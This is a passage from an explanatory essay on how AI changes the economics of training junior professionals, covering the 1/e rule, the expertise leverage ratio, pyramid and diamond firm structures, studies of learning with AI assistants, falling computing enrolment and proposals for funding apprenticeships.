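Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, modelled this bargain before generative AI, in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In their model, a junior with no money learns from a senior and can leave at any time with what they have learned, so the senior teaches gradually. Until training ends, everything the junior produces goes to the senior, and the junior stays only because there is more to learn.

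A junior will accept this for only a limited time. Suppose a junior could already produce $50,000 a year alone and would produce $100,000 when fully trained. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, an income of $100,000 a year starting in seven years is worth about as much today as $50,000 a year starting now, so this junior will work unpaid for at most seven years. A senior who wants to keep a junior for longer has to teach less at the start.

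Suppose training lasts *T* years, the interest rate is *r* and a trained expert produces *Y* a year. The junior then starts out producing *Y* × *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is a mathematical constant of about 2.72, and this output grows at the rate of interest. In today's money, each year of training is worth the same to the senior, so the total is

*V* = *T* × *Y* × *e*^(−*rT*)

A longer training period gives the senior more years of output, but each year is worth less. The table uses a trained output of $100,000 and an interest rate of 10 per cent.

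| Length of training | Junior's output at the start | Total value to the senior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $61,000 | $303,000 |
| 10 years | $37,000 | $368,000 |
| 15 years | $22,000 | $335,000 |
| 20 years | $14,000 | $271,000 |

The senior does best when *T* is 1/*r*, here ten years. The junior then starts out producing 1/*e* of an expert's output, about 37 per cent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the senior's best training length would be twenty years, but the junior's starting share would be the same. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/*e* rule" and find that it makes training inefficiently long. In their model, the senior could teach everything on the first day but would then earn nothing from it.

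In practice, juniors are paid and no senior can teach everything in a day, so the model is a better guide to what makes training profitable than to how long training lasts.

### A higher floor and a higher ceiling

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain, with two opposite effects. AI raises the skill a junior needs to be worth paying, because nobody will pay for work that AI can do better for almost nothing. It may also increase how much fully trained experts can produce.

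The result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained expert divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

Suppose an expert with AI produces $300,000 a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $100,000, a ratio of 3. The senior would want the junior to start at 1/*e* of $300,000, or about $110,000. That is above the $100,000 floor, so AI has not replaced any of the work the senior expected from the junior.

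If the figures are $350,000 for the senior and $150,000 for AI, the ratio is 2.33. The senior would like the junior to start at about the $129,000 level, but AI can do that work. The senior therefore has to teach the junior up to the $150,000 level before getting anything back, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for the junior's work. Training gets shorter and is no longer guaranteed to be profitable.

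However, a ratio below *e* does not mean that training will collapse. The next table applies the earlier formula to these cases, again with 10 per cent interest, for an expert who produced $200,000 before AI.

| | Expert's output | Floor | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | None | – | 10 years | $736,000 |
| Safe | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.00 | 10 years | $1,104,000 |
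| Not guaranteed | $350,000 | $150,000 | 2.33 | 8.5 years | $1,271,000 |
| Only the floor rises | $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.33 | 2.9 years | $432,000 |

Training is most profitable in the third row, even though its ratio is below *e*, because the expert's output has risen so much. Juniors do well there too, since they start with more knowledge and finish training sooner. In the last row, AI replaces beginners without helping experts, and the value of training falls by 41 per cent. If each new junior costs the firm $500,000 in supervision and mistakes, it would stop training people only in that row. Garicano (2025) also warns in his slides, *AI and the Future of Talent*, that collapse is more likely when taking on a junior is expensive.

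Nobody has published a measured ratio for a profession. Martinez (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, suggests that a company could compare what a highly trained person produces with AI and what AI produces alone. This matches the definition in an earlier version by Garicano and Rayo. It should give a similar number to a comparison with a novice, since a novice who barely outperforms AI produces about as much as AI does. But a firm that hires a junior in 2027 needs to know the ratio for the next several years, and what AI produces alone is rising quickly. Each time that output doubles, experts have to become twice as productive to keep the ratio constant.

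### Pyramids and diamonds

Garicano and Rayo's model covers one senior and one junior. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many juniors a firm needs to replace the seniors who leave.

Suppose a share *d*_h of seniors and a share *d*_l of juniors leave each year, and a junior has a probability *q* of learning enough in a year to become a senior. To keep the number of seniors steady, the juniors who qualify and stay must equal the seniors who leave. The long-run number of juniors per senior, or span, is therefore

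*S* = *d*_h / ((1 − *d*_l) × *q*)

If 10 per cent of seniors and 20 per cent of juniors leave each year and *q* is 0.05, the span is 2.5 and the firm is a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors. If AI helps juniors learn three times as fast, *q* rises to 0.15, the span falls to 0.83 and the firm becomes what consultants call a diamond, with fewer people at the bottom than in the tier above. The table assumes that a senior does twice as much work as a junior and that the total amount of work stays the same.

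| | Slow learning (*q* = 0.05) | Fast learning (*q* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 100 | 159 |
| Juniors | 250 | 132 |
| Juniors hired per year | 60 | 42 |
| Juniors who become seniors | 1 in 6 | 3 in 8 |

In this case, a smaller junior tier does not threaten the supply of senior experts, because the firm hires fewer people but more of them reach that level.

Productivity does not appear in the formula. If AI makes people faster at their jobs but does not change how quickly they learn or leave, the firm shrinks and eventually returns to its old mix of juniors and seniors. Pay changes in each case, because juniors accept lower pay now if promotion is closer or worth more.

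| AI raises | Seniors | Juniors | Span | Senior pay | Junior pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors' productivity | Down | Down | Same | Up | Down |
| Juniors' productivity | Down | Down | Same | Down | Up |
| Speed of learning | Up | Down | Down | Down | Down |

Junior employment falls in every row, so we can't tell from a fall in junior hiring which of these changes has occurred. The results depend on the amount of work staying fixed. If clients bought much more as prices fell, both tiers could grow.

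### Hiring freezes and lost cohorts

A firm can take a long time to return to its old shape. Suppose everyone in the firm with 100 seniors and 250 juniors becomes 50 per cent more productive. In the long run it needs 67 seniors and 167 juniors, the same span of 2.5 juniors per senior. But in the first year it still has 100 seniors, who can now do two-thirds of the work, so it needs only 100 juniors. It hires none that year instead of the usual 60, and lets 90 go. Five years later it is hiring about 38 a year, close to its new normal of 40.

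People who graduate in the first year are a lost cohort. They are as able as those who graduate a few years later, but they miss the work they would have learned from.

Some firms also overshoot. In one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, AI makes seniors much more productive than juniors. Their equations give roughly these numbers.

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
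| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

In the first period the seniors can do almost all the work, so the firm keeps hardly any juniors. Many seniors then leave with nobody to replace them, and the firm has to take on a large group of juniors. When those juniors qualify, it has too many seniors again and cuts back.

These swings depend partly on the length of a period. In the simulation 41 per cent of seniors leave each period, so a period would last about five years if 10 per cent left each year. With the yearly rates used earlier, the firm would overshoot only if a senior did more than 22 times as much work as a junior. Overshooting therefore seems more likely in medicine, where a specialist takes years to train, than in software, where a firm can promote a good developer fairly quickly.

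A shortage of seniors hurts a firm more when the seniors it promotes are better than the ones it can hire, perhaps because insiders know the clients or the code. Such a firm can't solve the shortage by recruiting from rivals. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, was thinking of this kind of shortage when he called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard".

### Learning from weaker mentors

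Even if every junior finds a job, the next generation of experts could be less skilled. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which juniors learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and eventually become as good as that expert.

Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 juniors, and each expert who takes on work needs four juniors. The best 25 experts then train all the juniors. If AI takes over half of the juniors' tasks, each expert needs only two, so the best 50 experts can take on work. Output rises at once and all 100 juniors still have jobs. But half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th and will later pass on what those weaker mentors taught them, so growth slows because the best methods reach fewer people.

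Juniors would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no money and cannot borrow, and AI has made their labour less valuable. The outcome could be better if AI also let each expert handle more projects. An expert who takes on twice as many projects would need four juniors again. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence is mainly falls in junior employment and anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. Routine legal work moving from the largest law firms to midsize ones could have a similar effect if junior jobs follow the work.

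There is better evidence that working near senior colleagues helps people learn. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company that closed some offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code and were more likely to get better jobs elsewhere.

The model's weak point is its assumption that juniors can learn tacit skills only from people. If an AI system has picked up the methods of the best experts, a junior at a small firm might learn some of those methods from the software.

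### Does AI speed up learning or weaken it?

The study of customer-support agents described earlier found that AI can speed up learning. Agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the assistant stopped working for a while, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

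In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found the opposite among software developers. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

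How the tool works also seems to matter. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot help with mathematics among nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did no clear harm to exam results.

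These results are compatible if people learn from AI when they have to understand and use its suggestions, but learn little when it finishes the task for them. A support agent has to read each suggestion and sees at once whether the customer is satisfied. A junior who accepts a finished piece of code or a draft contract may never find out why it works. As AI agents complete longer tasks on their own, more junior work is likely to involve accepting finished output. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 53 per cent of business leaders named slower development of junior staff as a concern.

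None of these experiments followed anyone for the years it takes to become an expert. Firms that adopted AI promoted juniors at slightly higher rates, but that may be only because those juniors had less competition.

If AI does weaken learning, Friebel and colleagues' formula implies that firms would need more juniors per senior, even though AI also gives them a reason to hire fewer. For example, a fall in *q* from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the long-run span from 2.5 to 3.1.

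Losing expertise could also make AI less useful. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI gives less help with unfamiliar problems, such as a new kind of legal case, and that whether it helps at all then depends largely on the user's own knowledge. Today's seniors acquired that knowledge before AI could do their work for them.

### Fewer computing students

Students are already reacting. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students who would have studied computing probably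 chose other subjects.

The fall among new students was probably larger than 12 per cent, because the figure covers students in all years of study and most of those already enrolled finish the degree they started. Press reports attribute the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible, but students may be responding as much to headlines about AI as to the job market.

Students who started in 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030 and could not become senior developers until several years later. If employers want more juniors by then, there will be fewer to hire, and those who stayed in the subject may do well. Friebel and colleagues' model does not include this effect, because firms in it can always find as many juniors as they want. Swings in student numbers could make a shortage of seniors last longer.

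### When firms train too few people

Afrouzi and colleagues offer a more optimistic model, in which AI automates work that juniors learn from but also creates new tasks that give them more to learn. When AI is still fairly expensive or weak, the new tasks have the larger effect and people become more skilled. When it is very cheap and productive, automation has the larger effect and learning on the job collapses.

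In between, firms automate too much and create too few new tasks. Each firm ignores how what its workers learn will benefit the whole industry, which is a version of Becker's problem. At the extreme, however, the collapse is efficient in the model. If AI can do everything cheaply enough, even a government that cared only about living standards would stop training experts.

The case for preserving junior training therefore depends on how soon AI can replace seniors too. If Patel's date of 2030 is right, most people who start now will not become senior in time to be needed. If Erdil's date of 2040 is closer, firms could be short of human experts for a decade because they trained too few. That shortage would be slow to correct, since surgeons and senior litigators take years to train.

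### Who could pay instead?

Governments could pay part of the cost of training juniors. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, according to Silicon Continent. In the earlier table, a firm that gains $432,000 from training a junior and spends $500,000 on it would need a subsidy of $68,000. But the government would not know which firms needed the money, so it would also pay many that would have trained juniors anyway.

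American medicine already pays for training partly with public money, since Medicare funds hospital residencies. Hospitals therefore depend less than law firms do on juniors' routine work to cover the cost. But public funding carries a risk, because Medicare's cap makes the supply of specialists depend on Congress as well as on what patients need.

Martinez mentions that firms could instead recover their costs by having trainees promise to work for lower pay for several years after qualifying. This addresses Becker's problem directly, but it can leave trainees stuck with a bad employer, or in debt for a skill that AI then makes worthless. Governments also restrict such contracts. California bans most contracts signed since January 2026 that make workers repay training costs if they leave.

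Competing firms could share the cost of training through an industry consortium. Each would still be tempted to stay out and hire the people the others had trained, so a consortium would probably work best where a professional body can require every firm to contribute.

Rayo prefers to change education so that graduates arrive able to do more than AI does alone. He would teach general principles that help people direct AI and judge its work. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026) recommends in-person exams and oral defences, in which students have to show their reasoning. These would make it harder to pass a course by using AI. But universities are best at teaching codified knowledge, which AI also has, and they would need to keep raising their standards as AI improved. Longer degrees would also shift the cost of training from employers to students and taxpayers.

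Firms can do some things themselves to develop senior experts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors do some of the work that AI can't yet handle, without using AI. Quality suffers at first, because seniors or AI-assisted staff would have done the work better. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, some firms expect juniors who use AI to explain what they changed in its output and what they doubt. This sacrifices much less quality than having juniors work unaided, and it fits the evidence that people learn more when they have to understand what AI gives them.

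A few companies are also hiring more juniors to try to avoid a later shortage. IBM has warned that cutting junior intake now could leave it short of experienced managers within a few years. Dropbox is taking on 25 per cent more interns and graduates, partly because they are used to working with AI. Both still face the problem Becker described, because rivals that trained nobody can offer these people more money once they are skilled.
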